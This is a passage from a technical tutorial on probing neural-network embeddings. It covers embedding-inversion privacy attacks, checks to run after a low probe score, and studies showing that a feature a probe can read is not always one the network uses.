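| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These figures depend on the attack as well as the embeddings, so they don't rank how much information the embeddings contain. The vec2text networks were trained on web prose, which may be why they did worst on code, and more corrections or a wider search might have raised every figure. Some of the success may also come from the decoder's knowledge of language, since many health questions begin with the same few words. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled embeddings to measure how much text the decoder could recover without the correct embedding.

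Newer attacks need less training data from the target system. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which learns a linear map from the target's embeddings to the attacker's own and then uses a text generator trained on public data. It also describes Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes sentences and the attacker checks their embeddings against the target. A shallow tree's low score is therefore no evidence that stored embeddings of private records are safe.

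### What to try after a low score

When a tree scores low, the cheapest checks should come first.

1. Add a linear probe. It takes seconds to fit and would solve the example with $x$ and $s$ at once. Include very small penalties among the settings, and keep the low-variance components.

2. Deepen the tree. Try one on all the principal components as well, since a rotation sometimes puts the feature on a single coordinate.

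3. Add data. Refit the probes on a quarter, a half and all of the training cases, choosing the settings afresh each time. If the validation score is still rising at the end, the probe is short of data. For the rainfall network, the additions should be whole weather stations. To compare two embeddings, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offer a way to estimate from a small pilot study how many cases are needed to tell them apart.

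4. Try a stronger decoder, such as boosted trees or a neural network. If the encoder is available, a search like SIPIT's can test candidate inputs against the embedding.

5. Plant a known feature. Give each case a random number, add it to the stored embedding along a fixed direction, and train the same probe to predict it.

The last step is to test the probe on a planted signal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this in a different kind of measurement, to distinguish a real absence from a broken estimator. In the example with $x$ and $s$, suppose the experimenter adds a random number with a variance of 1 to $e_1$. A linear probe recovers it with an R² of 0.5, because $x$ now acts as noise, but a four-leaf tree scores only about 0.04. Because the tree misses a feature known to be there, its low score for $x$ is not evidence that $x$ is absent.

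The planted feature should not be much stronger than the real one might be, or finding it is little evidence that the probe would find the real one. It helps to plant features of several strengths, some on one coordinate and some spread over many, and to report the weakest one the probe recovers. A low score then rules out a feature at least that strong stored in one of those ways, but the encoder may have stored the real one in another way.

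## Does a high score mean the network uses the feature?

A high held-out R² shows that a probe can recover a feature from the embedding. The network's later layers may still not use that feature, because the probe is trained separately and can rely on patterns that have no effect on those layers' output.

Suppose the rainfall network's embedding $h$ has 64 coordinates, and the next layer begins by computing 32 weighted sums of them, with weights $W$. At least 32 independent directions $v$ then satisfy $Wv = 0$, so moving the embedding along them changes nothing downstream:

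$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

If the encoder stores the temperature only along a direction that doesn't affect the forecast, a probe can recover the temperature exactly even though the network doesn't use it.

*Skip connections* make such leftovers more likely. They add a layer's input to its output, so if the layer computes $F(h)$, the next one receives $h + F(h)$. ResNet-50 and most transformers have them. A feature in $h$ stays in the sum unless $F(h)$ cancels it, and training encourages that only when keeping the feature raises the loss. A raw input can therefore reach a deep layer even if no earlier layer used it.

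### Features that the task cannot use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a particular property could not help. In one version, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They compared the resulting encoders with encoders trained on equally many ordinary sentence pairs, and probed both for tense on a separate set where guessing would be right half the time.

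The probe predicted tense almost equally well whether or not tense had been useful in training the encoder. For one architecture, its accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless and 82.9% when it had been useful. Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the encoders started with. When the encoders started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it still hardly mattered whether the task could use tense.

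In an artificial version, the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the experimenters inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less of it, which suggests that a network may keep a useless feature simply because it has spare capacity.

### Equal scores, unequal planning

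Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found that networks with nearly the same probe scores can perform very differently. They studied *world models*, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change in response to its actions. An encoder turns a camera image into 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions. The system then plans by distance:

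1. Encode an image of the goal.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences and predict the embedding that each would lead to.
3. Keep the 30 sequences whose predicted embeddings are closest to the goal's embedding.
4. Draw new sequences resembling those 30 and repeat, for 30 rounds in all.

The variants had the same encoder and predictor but different training objectives. The baseline, LeWM, includes a term called SIGReg that keeps the embeddings spread out, and one variant omits it. "Inverse-only" adds the task of inferring an action from the embeddings before and after it. DA-LeWM adds that task and a second one, inferring a demonstrator's action from the current and goal embeddings. "All-heads" also predicts rough stand-ins for reward and long-term value.

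The table gives results for PushT, in which the robot pushes a block to a required position and angle. "State" means simulator quantities such as the block's position. The other two targets are actions, which the probe predicts from two consecutive embeddings or from the current and goal embeddings. The encoder receives only pixels, so none of the targets is a raw input.

| Variant | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Goal-action $R^2$ | Success |
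|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |
| Without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 2.0% |

Among the four working variants, no probe score differs by more than 0.03, but the success rate ranges from 49.3% to 92.7%. The probes did detect the breakdown of the variant without SIGReg, whose state score was far worse than guessing the mean would give. Its embeddings had collapsed so close together that the worst plan in a random set had a cost only about 0.5% higher than the best.

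Rescaling an embedding coordinate can change which plan the planner chooses without changing R². Suppose one coordinate is the block's distance from its target and another is the robot's final speed, and both should be 0. Plan A leaves the block 1 unit away with a speed of 0.5. Plan B leaves it 2 units away with a speed of 0.1. Their squared distances from the goal are 1.25 and 4.01, so the planner chooses A. If the encoder multiplies the speed coordinate by 10, the squared distances become 26 and 5, and the planner chooses B. A tree or an ordinary linear probe has the same R² in both cases.

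Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by ranking 64 random plans by embedding distance and by true distance from the goal in the simulator. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for LeWM and between 0.41 and 0.42 for the three variants with extra tasks. This supports the explanation but accounts for only part of the difference in success, since Inverse-only had a slightly higher correlation than DA-LeWM (0.420 against 0.412) but succeeded far less often.

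The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues trained each variant only once. The gap depends on the amount of training, too. The table shows results after one pass through the data, but after ten passes DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWM. On Reacher, an arm-movement task, the gap was only 2 points even after one pass.

These results show that the arrangement of the information matters for this planner, and that the R² of a linear probe does not measure that arrangement. All the probes were linear, so a tree or a neural network might have separated the variants. The results don't show that the planner ignores the probed features. The planner evaluates plans by a distance that includes all 192 coordinates, so anything that moves the embedding affects the evaluation.

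### Removing a property and watching the output

A test of use has to change something inside the network and observe what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT by erasing a property from its last layer and measuring how well it could still predict words. Their erasing method, INLP, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the embeddings.
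2. Remove the part of every embedding that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common class.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
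|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59.3% achieved by always guessing the most common class, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the boundary information reduced accuracy somewhat, and edits to the middle layers had the largest effect. A claim that a network doesn't use a feature should therefore specify the layer and the task.

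The last row has a different problem, which is that removing any 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's embeddings destroys most of what they contain. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than INLP. They then tried gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average embedding and the average of the rest. Removing grammatical relations this way left word accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after random removal. Another method, LEACE, left it at 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original drop of 87 points suggested.

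The earlier example with $e_1 = x + s$ and $e_2 = s$, where a linear probe recovers $x$ as $e_1 - e_2$, also shows how INLP can go wrong. Suppose the network's output is simply $e_2$, and so doesn't use $x$. INLP removes the part of the embedding along the probe's weights, which subtracts $x/2$ from $e_1$ and adds $x/2$ to $e_2$, so both become $s + x/2$. The output now depends on $x$, and an experimenter who sees it change would wrongly conclude that the network had been using $x$. LEACE makes the smallest change that leaves no linear probe able to predict $x$ better than its mean does. Here it subtracts $x$ from $e_1$ and leaves $e_2$ alone, so the output stays the same.

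*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a general formula for the gap between the change a probe implies and the change an edit causes. For edits along the probe's weights, one term of the formula has the form of omitted-variable bias, the error that results when a regression leaves out a relevant predictor.

### What recent interventions have found

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. On harder versions of the task, probes estimated the depth, or number of open brackets, with a correlation of 0.67. But removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy by 97 percentage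 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

When Sharma and colleagues edited the inputs to the attention mechanism instead, they found that the depth and distance directions help it locate the right bracket. So the network does use this information, but not where the first edits removed it.

Larger networks show similar gaps between what a probe can read and what the network uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. Probes on its earliest internal states could read features computed from the input. Removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones, while replacing the whole state had a much stronger effect. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe on the language model OLMo-2-1B had a high R² for what an ideal predictor would believe about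 a hidden process. Interventions on the same model failed entirely, even when they replaced its full internal vector.

A network can also use a feature that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image changed the answer. In the last layer, the count was easy to read from the same positions, but replacing the vectors did not affect the answer.

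*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether training could have identified a feature, whether a probe can recover it, and which route through the network carries it. R² measures only recovery. In one experiment, the network's state had two parts, and its output could draw on either. The output got the required information from one part, so a probe on the other part could not recover it. When Vakalis restricted the output to the probed part, R² there rose as high as 0.877.

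In another experiment, the network could get a quantity either from single frames or from changes over time. Vakalis removed each source in turn to see which one supplied it. In a recurrent network, the probe's R² for the time-based source was about −0.03, yet that source still slightly improved the network's predictions. The probe's result also depends partly on chance. Of 20 training runs with identical settings, 9 crossed the probe's threshold and 11 did not, so a finding about one trained network may not hold for another trained the same way.

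### How an edit can mislead

If the output stays the same after a feature is removed, that is evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, but only if the removal worked. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed one direction that encoded whether a statement was true, but a new probe could still recover the answer from the remaining directions. Removing more directions helped at one layer but barely helped at another, so the paper calls its result uninterpretable instead of negative. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) likewise drew no causal conclusion after its steering method failed a check set in advance.

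The same problem affects edits based on a decision tree. If coordinates 17 and 40 both follow the temperature and the tree splits only on coordinate 17, replacing that coordinate with its mean leaves the temperature readable from coordinate 40, so the experimenter has to fit a new probe after every edit to check what remains. *Refit the Probe* also warns that weights learned on standardised coordinates point in a different direction in the original embedding, so using them there without converting them removes something the probe never measured.

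Edits can also disturb other features. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the subject's number from singular to plural, or erased it, then used separately trained probes to check whether the edit had fully changed the subject's number (*completeness*) and left the other noun's number alone (*selectivity*). Every method had a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Switching a property to another value was more reliable than erasing it.

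*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports side effects from editing the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, but the same edits turned 21% of the model's previously correct answers about other concepts into wrong ones.

A further danger, described by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, is that editing an embedding can move it outside its natural range. Suppose the network's natural embeddings fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Transplanting the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods do move embeddings out of their natural range. This is harmless if the displacement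 doesn't affect the later layers' computation, but misleading if it activates pathways that real inputs never activate, because the output then changes for reasons unrelated to the network's normal operation.

Even a clean edit provides limited evidence. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that removing a component can show that a behaviour depends on it without revealing what information the component carries.

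Raw features allow a simpler test, because the experimenter can change the input directly. For example, the experimenter can run the rainfall network twice on the same readings, changing only the temperature from 10 degrees to 12. If such changes never alter the forecast in any realistic case, the network does not use the temperature, however high the R² for temperature is. If the forecast changes, and the embedding is the only path from the inputs to the output, the later layers must be responding to some difference between the two embeddings.

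The network may not be responding to the pattern that the probe reads. To test this, the experimenter can shift the 10-degree embedding along a linear probe's direction until the probe reads 12, then compare the new forecast with the network's real forecast for 12 degrees. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests for a similar property, which it calls *intervention faithfulness*. It measures this with the *intervention loss*, the average squared difference between the output after an edit and the output that the new feature value should produce. A lower loss means greater faithfulness. The paper finds that probes without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail this test. Linear probes are easier to test this way than trees, because a tree has thresholds to cross rather than a single direction to move along.

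### When readability is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the feature. Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of patient records, and an outsider trains a probe that recovers each patient's age. The probe exposes private information even if the hospital's network ignores age.

Researchers who erase sensitive information from embeddings judge success by what a new probe can recover. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) define leakage as the performance of a probe trained to predict the erased property. Their method repeatedly edits the embeddings to mislead a neural-network probe and trains a fresh probe every eight rounds, because a new one can detect traces that the old one missed. Erasing gender may also damage information about profession if the two are correlated. Avitan and colleagues try to limit this damage by keeping each edit within the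 range of nearby natural embeddings.

Scientists who reuse embeddings are in the same position as the outsider. Someone who maps soil moisture from AlphaEarth's 64 numbers fits a new model to them and never runs Google's decoders, so what those decoders use is irrelevant. Ravichander and colleagues criticize probes but accept this use of them. They write that when researchers reuse a representation for another task, probing can reveal what it encodes "irrespective of how that encoding came to be".

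The probe should still resemble the intended use. A high R² is encouraging for a scientist who plans to fit a regression to the embeddings, but less informative for one who wants to search for similar places by distance, as the planner in Wang and colleagues' study searched for good actions. The second scientist should also check directly whether places with nearby embeddings have similar soil moisture.
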